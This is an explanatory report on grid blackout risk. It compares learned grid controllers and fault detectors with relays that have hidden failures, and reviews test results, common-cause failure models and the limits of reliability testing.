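NERC's older standard for generators, PRC-024, restricted how owners could set voltage and frequency protection. It didn't directly require a plant to keep supplying power, so an inverter could comply and still cut its output for another reason, such as a phase jump. NERC's draft *PRC-024-4* (2024) narrowed that standard mainly to synchronous machines, while a separate standard, PRC-029, set ride-through requirements for inverters. In May 2025, NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind, on the performance and modelling of inverter-based plants. FERC approved both standards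 that July.

A performance requirement has an advantage over disclosure because the owner must keep the plant connected whether or not the grid operator understands the software. But the regulator has to specify the conditions in advance. A rule that a plant must survive a voltage dip of a certain depth and length would have allowed South Australia's counters, which cut wind farms' output after repeated dips. AEMO concluded that Australia's standards contained no specific requirement that would have prevented the loss of generation.

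Model validation has a similar limit, since tests against ordinary faults can reveal a wrong parameter but not a function like those counters. Engineers can look for such functions by running the manufacturer's model through sequences of dips, but only if the model includes them. The new rules should improve the models, but the Odessa result predates those rules, and only another large disturbance will show how well models submitted under them perform.

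In Spain, a decree of November 2025 ordered Red Eléctrica to review several aspects of how it operates the grid, including the response to fast voltage changes and the records that investigators need after an incident. CNMC's *Informe de recomendaciones y medidas propuestas a raíz del incidente eléctrico* (2026) describes this review and proposes further changes. It also warns that very detailed regulation can become an excuse for not fully meeting broader legal duties. The expert panel's recommendations are voluntary.

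One of those recommendations is that grid operators investigate every unexpected generator trip in normal operation, so that they find bad settings before a larger disturbance occurs. Spain had a similar warning, though from customers' equipment rather than generators. Rouco, Lobato and Echavarren report that on 22 April 2025, six days before the blackout, abnormal voltages caused overvoltage protection to disconnect ten railway substations, and a refinery in Cartagena also lost its connection.

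## How far does a learned controller resemble a relay with a hidden failure?

A learned controller can work well in ordinary conditions and respond badly to a disturbance that its training didn't cover, much as a relay with a hidden defect behaves normally until a nearby fault exposes it. The resemblance is weaker when engineers look for the cause, because a learned controller has no stuck contact to find, and for some grid conditions nobody has specified what it should do.

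No published study appears to compare learned controllers directly with relays that have hidden failures. *Review and prospect of hidden failure*, by Zhao, Li and colleagues, comes closest by extending the term from relays to the automatic devices that keep a grid stable, but it is not about learned controllers. The test results below are the researchers' own, while the comparison with relays is an inference from those results and from the research on relays.

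### Where learned controllers are in use

At least one national grid operator lets AI act without prior approval. Swissgrid's Optimizer Autopilot predicts how much balancing power Switzerland will need, chooses the cheapest offers and activates them automatically (Swissgrid, 2026). Swissgrid brought it into operation between January and May 2025, and operators regularly check the results. Swissgrid doesn't name the method behind the software, so it may be closer to a forecasting program with fixed rules than to a controller trained by trial and error.

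In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and adjusts itself to earn more of a reward that its designers have defined. Xinhua Silk Road's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026) reports a pilot of this method on the local distribution grid of one Chinese county.

Elsewhere, AI mostly advises. Verdantix's *Market Insight*, a consultancy summary, describes adoption as growing in forecasting and planning but limited in real-time autonomous control. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) describes the arrangement one European research project has in mind, in which software recommends a way to relieve an overloaded line and a human dispatcher accepts it or looks for another.

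Some advisory tools don't yet use machine learning. GridOptions, a tool at the Dutch grid operator TenneT, suggests changes to the connections inside substations. According to *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova, 2025), it covers only eight substations, relies on ordinary power flow calculations and is too slow for anything but day-ahead planning. Its developers propose using machine learning to speed it up.

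Learned protection is mostly at the research stage. Several studies listed in *A Scoping Review of Machine Learning Applications in Power System Protection* (2025) report accuracy near 100 percent, but on simulated data. Idaho National Laboratory's *SI-Assisted Fault Detection* rates the technology at 7 on a nine-level readiness scale, but the rated category includes spotting equipment problems early, where a false alarm leads to an inspection rather than the loss of a line.

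### Outages missing from the training data

Many controllers trained by reinforcement learning still fail too often for their failures to be hidden. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of standard tests developed with European grid operators. A controller has to keep a simulated grid running for a month, making a decision every five minutes. On a 14-bus grid, the best of three common methods lasted 74 percent of the month on average, and 99 percent with an added rule to do nothing while every line was below 95 percent of its limit.

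On grids of 36 and 118 buses, where lines also failed at random, the best result was 29 percent, even with the smallest set of switching actions. Longer training might have helped, since each run was limited to 48 hours. Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, tried a more powerful method based on AlphaZero, the chess and Go program, but still concluded that reinforcement learning needs some added rules from grid engineering.

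De Jong and colleagues trained neural-network controllers that perform much better. The controllers learned to imitate slower "expert" programs, which simulate many possibilities to find a good switching action. The grid had 14 buses and 20 lines, and the training data covered the intact grid and six versions with one line out. The researchers then tested the controllers with either of two other lines out.

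The study compared an ordinary neural network, which receives all the measurements as one long list, with a graph network, whose structure follows the connections in the grid. It also included a graph network trained on the two new outages, to show what was possible with the right data.

| Controller | Matched the expert's action on familiar layouts | Matched it with the new outages | Days completed with the new outages |
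|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 76.6% | 34.7% | 83.7% |
| Graph network | 78.5% | 65.1% | 88.0% |
| Graph network trained on the new outages | Not tested | 80.7% | 92.7% |
| Best expert program | | | 93.1% |
| No action at all | | | 54.2% |

The ordinary network matched the expert less than half as often when the outages were unfamiliar, but it still completed most days. De Jong and colleagues suggest that several different actions are often acceptable, so many mismatches are harmless. The missing data most clearly hurt the graph network, which failed on 12.0 percent of days instead of 7.3 percent.

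Safeguards reduced the number of failures but not the graph network's relative disadvantage. In the most cautious version, the controller simulated each action before taking it and handed control to the best expert program whenever a line exceeded its limit. The graph network then failed on 4.6 percent of days, compared with 1.5 percent for the one trained on the new outages.

Unfamiliar grid layouts sometimes cause less harm than this. *Topology-Aware Graph Reinforcement Learning for Energy Storage Systems Optimal Dispatch* (2026) reports only a modest decline in performance when learned battery controllers had to work on rearranged versions of their training grids.

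### A fault detector that flagged almost everything

Learned relays can fail more abruptly. In *EvEMTBench*, Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues (2026) trained fault detectors to decide whether each 50-millisecond window of simulated voltages and currents contained a fault. The training data included many operating conditions on the same grid. The final test used a fixed operating condition and a preset range of faults, so it differed from the training data in several ways at once.

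The researchers used a simple overcurrent relay as a baseline, which reports a fault when the current exceeds a threshold. They scored each detector by averaging the share of fault windows it flagged and the share of fault-free windows it left alone. A detector that flags everything scores 0.5, because it gets 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second.

On a small grid with double lines, using measurements from one end of a line, the overcurrent threshold scored 0.916 in the final test. The learned detector scored 0.499 because it flagged nearly every window as a fault. This detector was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The researchers had chosen it from five learned models because it did best on held-out data from the training conditions. An engineer who followed the same sensible procedure would have had no warning that the detector would fail on this grid.

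Neural networks with measurements from both ends of the line scored about 0.99 in the final test on the same grid, and random forests did well on some other grids, so the result isn't evidence against learned relays in general. All the fault-free windows came from just before or after a fault, so the experiment doesn't show how often the detectors would trip during ordinary switching.

### What keeps a bad response hidden?

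A stuck timer in Elizondo de la Garza's backup relay could go unnoticed because the timer was in series with a fault detector. Some learned controllers have a similar arrangement. De Jong and colleagues' networks stay inactive until the loading reaches 97 percent, and the added rule in RL2Grid works the same way. Such rules improve performance, but no one sees how the learned part responds until the grid is already under strain.

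A controller that has learned nothing useful can also appear to work. On de Jong and colleagues' intact grid, taking no action got through 60 percent of days. They note that reinforcement learning often produces a controller that does nothing, because the normal layout is usually satisfactory. Such inaction is closer to a relay's failure to trip than to a hidden failure as engineers define it.

Fault detectors can also give almost no false alarms until a disturbance. Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues (2026), in *Protection-Oriented Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Fault Detection in Power Systems*, tested several on 9,022 simulated faults. Their best learned detector gave a false alarm in about one case in 9,000 before the fault, but in one case in nine after the fault had been cleared. These alarms were momentary signals, not breaker trips. Detectors that aren't learned can have the same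 weakness. A simple one based on unbalanced current gave no false alarms before the fault, but gave them in about one case in five afterwards.

Swissgrid's autopilot is less like a relay in this respect because it acts throughout the day. Mistakes in ordinary conditions would soon show up in balancing costs or the grid's frequency. Only mistakes in unusual conditions could stay hidden for long.

### Can engineers list the possible failures?

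Tamronglak's method produces a list of a relay's possible defects and the conditions that would expose each one. The list may be incomplete, but whatever the defect, the relay either opens its breaker wrongly or fails to open it.

With a learned controller, engineers can list the possible actions but not the conditions that will lead to a wrong one. There are also far more actions. Marchesini and colleagues give a formula for the number of ways to reconnect the equipment at a substation where each item can connect to either of two busbars:

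2^(lines + generators + loads − 1) − 2^(generators + loads) − 1

A substation with four lines, two generators and one load has 64 − 8 − 1, or 55, possible arrangements. Some substations on the larger test grids have more than 65,000. Other versions of the controller can change the output of power stations, curtail wind and solar plants, or charge batteries, by continuously variable amounts. Most of these actions are right in some conditions and wrong in others, so listing the possible actions doesn't identify the failures.

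A learned relay, like an ordinary one, can make only two kinds of error, but the conditions that trigger them are hard to list. In *Characterizing Cross-Relay Generalization Failure in Machine Learning-Based Power System Protection*, Nadayil Kizhakkethil, Oelhaf and colleagues (2026) tested a fairly small fault detector with about 770,000 adjustable numbers. Training sets these numbers together, so generally no single one does the job of a timer or a contact.

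Grid controllers have more time to correct a mistake. In one of Tjhay and colleagues' simulations, false data led a controller to push the grid far from its normal state, and the controller brought it back within about 20 steps, or 100 minutes. After a smaller deviation, it needed about 200 steps, or nearly 17 hours. That may be soon enough if the grid is only inefficient in the meantime. But the 2003 blackout spread from Ohio to New York in seven minutes. A controller that acts every five minutes could have made only one or two decisions in that time.

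### Do copies fail together?

Two relays of the same model share its design flaws, but they may differ in wiring, wear and settings. Copies of a trained network are identical, so they respond the same way to the same measurements. But copies in different places receive different measurements, so a flaw they all share may affect only some of them.

Nadayil Kizhakkethil and colleagues tested this on a simulated 110-kilovolt grid with three substations in a row. They trained a detector at each of eight relays to recognise a fault anywhere on the grid, then tried it at the other seven. On average, the share of fault-free windows wrongly flagged rose from 8.8 percent at the original relay to 34.1 percent elsewhere:

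| Where the detector moved | Fault-free windows wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| To another relay at the same substation | 9.6% |
| From one end substation to the other | 13.2% |
| From an end substation to the middle one | 36.0% |
| From the middle substation to an end one | 67.0% |

A utility that trained a detector at the middle substation and installed copies at both ends would therefore have the same problem at each end. The figures come from one small grid and a deliberately basic network, so other designs may do much better or worse. A conventional relay can also misbehave if engineers copy its settings to an unsuitable line, but they know which settings depend on the line and can recalculate them.

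Training each controller separately may not make their failures independent. De Jong and colleagues trained five ordinary networks from different random starting points, and all five matched the expert only about 35 percent of the time on the new outages. The networks shared a gap in their training data, which acted as a common cause. The average scores don't show whether the five networks made the same mistakes at the same moments, which is what matters for a cascade.

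### Finding the fault and repairing it

North American utilities report about 1,100 relay misoperations a year, but no comparable record exists for learned controllers. One reason may be that utilities don't keep the necessary data. An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) said most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why".

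Simulations are a doubtful substitute. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) compares a learned controller with a rule-based one, first in a simulation and then at a real industrial energy plant:

| | Rule-based | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cost, simulated | 8.8 cents/kWh | 7.2 cents/kWh |
| Operating cost, real plant | 8.3 cents/kWh | 8.6 cents/kWh |
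| Temperature deviation, simulated | 1.1 K | 0.9 K |
| Temperature deviation, real plant | 1.1 K | 3.5 K |

The real test lasted only three days, so the small difference in cost may not mean much. The temperature result is more worrying, because the learned controller had been slightly better than the rules in a calibrated simulation.

In one respect, a learned controller is easier to inspect than a relay. Technicians can't see a defect in a relay's wiring by studying its diagram, and at Round Up in 1996 routine maintenance missed the corroded connection. An engineer with a copy of a trained network can give it any set of measurements and see exactly how it responds, without risk to the grid. De Jong and colleagues' ordinary network takes about half a millisecond per decision, so an engineer could check millions of cases in an hour.

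It is difficult to choose which cases to test. Tjhay and colleagues fed false data to a controller on a simulated 14-bus grid. With random errors at about one step in five, the grid survived about 95 percent as long as with correct data. They then trained a second program to find the most damaging errors, and the grid survived less than 30 percent as long. Random testing alone would have made the controller look reliable. However, the second program represented a deliberate attack, and such damaging combinations of errors may be very rare by chance.

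Overall scores can also hide a detector's flaws. When Nadayil Kizhakkethil and colleagues moved their detectors to other relays, the F1 score, a standard measure, stayed at 0.73 even though false alarms almost quadrupled, because the detectors missed fewer faults. The researchers also measured how much the networks' internal signals differed between locations, but the differences didn't reliably predict where errors would increase.

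Once engineers find a gap, they can retrain the controller. De Jong and colleagues showed that this can work, but they trained their graph networks only on the new outages, so the experiment doesn't show whether filling a gap in an existing controller would worsen its other responses. Replacing a relay's broken timer doesn't carry that risk, although a technician may introduce a new mistake.

### Is there a specification to break?

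A hidden failure is a departure from a known specification. The timer in the Goshen relay was supposed to delay the trip and didn't, so investigators could call it defective without deciding whether the trip was good for the grid. A learned controller may encounter a state for which nobody has specified the right response. One could object that the controller hasn't failed in that case, and that a search for its hidden failures is a search for something undefined.

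The objection is weak for learned relays because they have the same job as ordinary ones. A detector that reports a fault on a healthy grid has made an error, regardless of its training data.

It is much stronger against controllers that manage a whole grid. De Jong and colleagues judged their networks against expert programs, but those programs also failed on some days, and an action that differed from the expert's was often acceptable. RL2Grid specifies required outcomes, including that the grid must meet all demand and stay connected, but a controller can meet those requirements and still leave the grid too weak to survive the next outage. Training controllers to stay within explicit limits didn't guarantee that they would. In Marchesini and colleagues' tests, controllers trained this way overloaded lines more severely than the others.

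But the specification matters more for investigating a blackout than for what happens on the grid. In 2003, the relays on Sammis–Star and several later lines operated according to their settings and still spread the cascade. When a line trips, its power shifts to other lines in the same way whether or not the relay was defective. A blackout risk assessment therefore has to include harmful responses that meet the specification.

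A grid controller that does what its training rewarded, with bad results, is more like those sound relays than the one at Goshen. Engineers who had the relays' settings, though, could have calculated in advance which combinations of voltage and current would trip them. They can also calculate a learned controller's response to any state they think of, but they have no short formula for all the states in which that response would be harmful.

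## How can a simulator represent a learned controller whose faults are unknown?

A simulator can give a learned controller some chance of acting wrongly whenever a disturbance exposes it, as Chen and colleagues did for relays. The modeller has to supply a rule for when the controller counts as exposed, a probability of a wrong action that depends on the state of the grid, a set of possible wrong actions, and a term for several controllers acting wrongly together. This scheme combines relay research with reliability engineering and is a proposal, not an established method. The modeller often has little evidence for any of these inputs, and can then only vary the assumptions and see which conclusions change.

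Suppose a learned controller runs each of 20 battery sites, and each site supplies 50 megawatts. The grid can absorb the sudden loss of two sites, but losing three or more means cutting off customers.

### When does a controller count as exposed?

The early relay models exposed only the lines next to a tripped line to hidden failures. That rule suits a learned controller poorly, because the controller responds to measurements that a fault can change over a wide area, as happened near Odessa. A better rule would expose a controller when its own measurements cross a threshold, such as voltage below 90 percent of normal, or when the grid has a layout missing from the controller's training data. Developers know their controllers' thresholds and training data, and recordings of past faults show how far voltage dips spread. The rule may also need to include past events, since South Australia's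 wind turbines stopped only after riding through several dips.

If the developer discloses nothing, the modeller can treat every disturbance as exposing every controller. This produces many more exposures, so the probability of a wrong action at each one must be lower to give the same total. As with relays, this probability means little until the modeller has defined an exposure.

### How does the probability depend on the state of the grid?

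The modeller could sort grid conditions into classes, such as normal operation, one line out, and one line out with low voltage, and use tests to estimate a failure probability for each class. Chen and colleagues' relay model instead uses a single curve that rises with a line's loading.

A learned controller's errors may not become steadily more likely as strain on the grid increases. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that software fails because of specific, non-obvious combinations of events, not because some identifiable stress becomes excessive. A controller that chooses between separate switching actions might respond correctly at 80 and 95 percent voltage but wrongly at 88 percent. Without test results, the modeller should try several curves for error probability against grid strain, including some that peak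 in moderate conditions.

### Which wrong actions are possible?

The relay models had to represent only one wrong action, an unnecessary trip. A battery controller could disconnect its site, freeze at the last output, or charge when it should discharge. The equipment's ratings limit the damage. A site that switches from full discharge to full charge changes the supply by 100 megawatts, twice as much as if it disconnected. If nobody knows which errors are likely, the modeller should simulate each one separately. Averaging them could hide the harm, because one battery wrongly charging and another wrongly discharging would cancel out.

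Records of past errors help only if they show what the controller did. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) considered a safety monitor in a self-driving car. They calculated how many more correct decisions it would need to restore confidence if it made one error after about 900 billion correct decisions. An analysis that distinguished false alarms from missed alarms required about 10 trillion. Analyses that merged the two kinds of error required about a thousandth as many, even though their assumptions were meant to be cautious. The distinction made no difference when there had been no errors.

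Testing can also indicate how incomplete the list of errors is. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes one definition of an unseen failure, which is a failure that existing safeguards would not address. The goal is then to control the remaining probability of such a failure. The older Good–Turing formula estimates the chance that the next test reveals a new type of failure by dividing the number of types that have appeared exactly once by the number of tests. If six types have appeared exactly once in 3,000 tests, that chance is about 0.2 percent. The estimate applies only to the conditions that the tests sample.

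### What if the controllers share a fault?

Nuclear engineers faced this problem with backup safety equipment, because a single cause could disable all of it. Their best-known solution is the beta-factor model, which goes back to Fleming's *Reliability model for common mode failures in redundant safety systems* (1974). Beta is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a shared cause, and the model assumes that a shared cause disables every component in the group.

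Suppose each of the 20 controllers has a 1 percent chance of disconnecting its site when a disturbance exposes it. With a beta of 10 percent, 0.9 percentage points of that chance come from the controller's own faults and 0.1 from a shared fault that disconnects all 20. In the related binomial failure rate model, each component may survive a shared shock. In the last column of the table, a shock accompanies 0.5 percent of disturbances and gives each controller a 20 percent chance of failing.

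| | Independent faults | Shared fault disables all 20 | Shared shock disables some |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given controller fails | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Average loss per disturbance | 10 MW | 10 MW | 10 MW |
| Chance that three or more fail | 0.10% | 0.17% | 0.5% |
| Chance that all 20 fail | 10⁻⁴⁰ | 0.1% | 10⁻¹⁶ |

No measurement of the average controller could distinguish these cases, but a planner who assumed independence would dismiss the loss of all 1,000 megawatts as impossible. Of the two kinds of dependence, shared shocks make losing three or more sites more likely than the beta-factor model does, but they leave the loss of all 20 practically impossible.

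Engineers set beta from operating data, expert judgement or a checklist, according to Rausand and Lundteigen's lecture slides, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*. The checklist in IEC 61508, an international safety standard, gives values of 0.5 to 5 percent for logic devices and 1 to 10 percent for sensors and the equipment that carries out the action. Critics say that some of its questions are ambiguous and that nobody has explained the scores. The binomial model has a different problem, because estimating the frequency of shocks requires a count of those that caused no failure. Utilities similarly lack a count of the times relays correctly did nothing.

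These checklist values are a poor guide to copies of one trained network. Beta would be 100 percent if the copies received identical measurements, but measurements differ between sites, so it may be much lower. Without joint tests, the modeller has to consider every beta from 0 to 100 percent, and over that range the chance of losing all 20 sites rises from practically zero to 1 percent.

The beta-factor model assumes that a component fails either alone or together with every other component in its group. In nuclear plants, the model has been reasonably accurate for groups of three or four components but tends to overestimate the risk for larger groups. Copies of the same software may fit the assumption better than 20 pumps would.

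### Why random errors are not enough

In the beta-factor model, shared failures occur at random times. A learned controller's errors are more likely to depend on grid conditions, and they may occur when the grid is least able to withstand them.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 disturbances, ten leave the grid too weak to survive losing the batteries. If all the controllers disconnect in a random 1 percent of disturbances, the expected number of blackouts is 0.1. If they disconnect in exactly the ten dangerous disturbances, the error rate is still 1 percent, but there are ten blackouts.

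Controllers with no defect in common can still fail together for this reason. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, studied programs that separate teams write to the same specification. They defined the difficulty of an input as the proportion of such programs that fail on it. For two randomly chosen programs:

chance that both fail = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

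The failures are independent only if the variance is zero, meaning that every input is equally difficult. In the battery example, suppose each controller has a 90 percent chance of failing in the worst 1 percent of disturbances and a 0.1 percent chance in the rest. The average failure rate is still about 1 percent, but three or more controllers fail in about 1 percent of disturbances, ten times as often as if failures were independent. All 20 controllers fail in 0.12 percent of disturbances.

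An experiment by Knight and Leveson supports the idea that separately written programs fail together. They tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, according to *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993). The versions failed on an average of 0.07 percent of inputs, and far more failures coincided than independence would predict. The experiment doesn't provide figures for learned controllers, but it adds to the doubt that training them separately makes their errors independent.

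Random errors at a fixed rate also leave out feedback, such as the spiral of rising voltage and disconnections in the Iberian blackout, because they don't become more likely as the voltage rises. A modeller could include this feedback by making the probability of an error depend on voltage, but only if they knew or correctly guessed how the controllers respond.

### How much can testing show?

If a controller acts wrongly with probability p at each exposure, the chance of no errors in n independent exposures is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. So with 95 percent confidence, 300 exposures without an error put the error rate below about 1 percent, and 3,000 put it below about 0.1 percent. The tests have to sample the conditions of interest, because 3,000 error-free exposures in normal operation would show almost nothing about how the controller acts when voltage is low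 and a line is out.

Real disturbances supply this evidence slowly. If the 20 battery sites each experience ten relevant disturbances a year, they accumulate 200 exposures a year, and 3,000 would take 15 years if the sites' errors were independent. But all the sites experience the same disturbances, so their errors may tend to coincide. In that case there may be only ten independent trials a year, and establishing the same bound would take 300 years.

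Butler and Finelli's best-known calculation is much more discouraging because it uses aircraft-like standards of safety. If the probability of failure during a ten-hour mission is one in a billion, the expected time to see even one failure is over a million years with one test unit, or 114 years with 10,000. But the testing time depends heavily on how often the system receives an input. If it received one a month and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected time would be only 16 days. Butler and Finelli set such systems aside because they are usually not real-time systems. A grid controller that intervenes only in rare disturbances is closer to the 16-day case, provided that engineers can simulate the disturbances quickly and realistically.

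Testing for shared faults is harder. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, two would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, 1,000 times as often, a century of testing would still have about a 90 percent chance of showing no joint failure, which would appear to confirm independence.

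For software with no history, Littlewood and Strigini show that after a period of operation without failure, there is an even chance that the next failure will come within another period of the same length. They also note that repairing a fault can introduce a new one, and that only long operation without failure seems able to rule this out. Retraining a learned controller carries the same risk, so earlier test results may no longer apply.

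The 3/n rule also assumes that no test fails. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives a formula for estimating the failure rate when some tests do fail. Under this formula, estimating a true rate of 0.05 percent to within 0.05 percentage points requires about 7,700 random tests. The paper notes that existing test cases often don't follow the distribution of real operating conditions, in which case the number of tests alone is misleading.

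Later work has softened some of these conclusions. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, deny that they ever set a fixed numerical limit. They say cheaper computing has made extensive simulated testing feasible, so other doubts now matter more, such as whether the test equipment is accurate and the rule for judging each response is right. Engineers may not even agree on how a grid controller should respond.

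*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is difficult.

Bayesian methods can combine tests with earlier evidence, but *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that with few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the analyst's prior assumptions. Salako and Muhammad calculated the lowest confidence consistent with limited assumptions. When they allowed some doubt about whether the tests were independent, this confidence rose at first and then fell towards zero as the failure-free run grew longer. A very long run could mean that the software is reliable, or only that easy conditions have persisted.

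### Should the modeller use one value, a range or the worst case?

A single value is easy to use but suggests that the modeller knows more than they do. In the battery example, an error rate of 1 percent and a beta of 10 percent give a 0.17 percent chance of cutting off customers at each disturbance. Both inputs are guesses, and the result does not show how much it depends on them.

Using the upper limit of a range doesn't guarantee a cautious answer. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) stresses that claims about reliability are rarely certain. Suppose an engineer is 95 percent sure that the error rate is below 0.1 percent but has no idea what it is otherwise. In the worst case, the average error rate is 0.95 × 0.1 percent + 0.05 × 100 percent, or about 5.1 percent, nearly all of which comes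 from the 5 percent chance that the engineer is wrong.

Carrying the range of possible input values through to the result shows the uncertainty, but the range of results may be too wide to use. If the error rate is between 0.1 and 5 percent and beta is between 0 and 100 percent, the chance of cutting off customers ranges from about 0.0001 to 7.5 percent. Treating all input values as equally likely would narrow that range, but it would add another assumption.

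It can also be hard to tell which end of a range is pessimistic. With an error rate of 1 percent, raising beta from 0 to 100 percent increases the chance of cutting off customers from 0.1 to 1 percent. With an error rate of 5 percent, the same change reduces that chance from 7.5 to 5 percent, because independent errors are common enough that three often coincide.

A worst-case simulation could switch all 20 batteries from full discharge to full charge, which changes the supply by 2,000 megawatts. Such a simulation shows how much damage the controllers could do, but not how likely that damage is. A planner who relied on it would reject almost any controller of a large plant. The worst action also depends on the conditions, since extra charging is dangerous when generation is short but helpful when there is a surplus. A modeller who chooses one worst action in advance may miss a more damaging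 one.

Conclusions about which option is better can survive when the absolute risk remains unknown. Suppose the utility can either buy enough reserve to cover the loss of five sites or halve both the independent and the shared errors. With an initial error rate of 1 percent, the chances of cutting off customers at each disturbance are:

| Beta | No change | More reserve | Half as many errors |
|---|---|---|---|
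| 0% | 0.10% | Under 0.00001% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.17% | 0.10% | 0.06% |
| 100% | 1% | 1% | 0.5% |

Halving the errors cuts the risk by at least half for any value of beta. Whether it is better than adding reserve depends on whether beta is above or below about 2.5 percent. That threshold is within IEC 61508's range for logic devices, so even an engineer who trusted the checklist couldn't use it to choose between the options.

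A useful report would give the 2.5 percent threshold and say that nobody has measured beta for these controllers. If the same option had been best at every plausible value of beta, the utility could choose it without measuring beta. Salako and Muhammad likewise say that the exact value of one of their parameters doesn't matter when the result isn't sensitive to it.

The report should also state which assumptions stayed fixed. Every figure in the table depends on the assumptions that errors disconnect batteries and are unrelated to stress on the grid. If the controllers failed mainly after other generators had tripped, the extra reserve might already be in use.

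### Running the real controller

If the developer supplies the trained controller, the modeller can run it inside the simulation. At each step, the program calculates the measurements at every site, passes them to that site's copy of the controller, and applies the resulting actions before recalculating the grid. A compiled black box is enough, as long as it includes everything that can disconnect the site.

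If the simulator runs the learned controller itself, the modeller no longer has to guess how the controller responds to stress or how often its copies err together. The simulated conditions determine both, along with the feedback between controllers. This is a large improvement over random errors, and a modeller who can get the controller should use it.

The grid model must produce the measurements that the controller uses, so a DC power flow can't test a response to low voltage. The simulated controller must also have the same version and settings as the one in service. Mismatches of this kind were a problem with the plant models at Odessa.

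A trained network usually gives the same response to the same inputs, so repeating one simulation adds nothing. The modeller has to vary the grid conditions, and the 3/n rule then applies to the conditions sampled. A second program could search for the most harmful conditions, as Tjhay and colleagues' program did for data errors, but this wouldn't show how often those conditions occur.

Some causes of failure lie outside the network, such as a broken sensor, a delayed message or an update that reaches only half the sites. The modeller still needs to estimate how likely these are, including how likely they are to affect several controllers at once. Equipment records may help with sensors and communications. The best evidence of error in the simulator itself is a comparison with the real plant. This error can be large, as shown by the industrial energy controller that kept temperatures steady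 in simulation but not in service.
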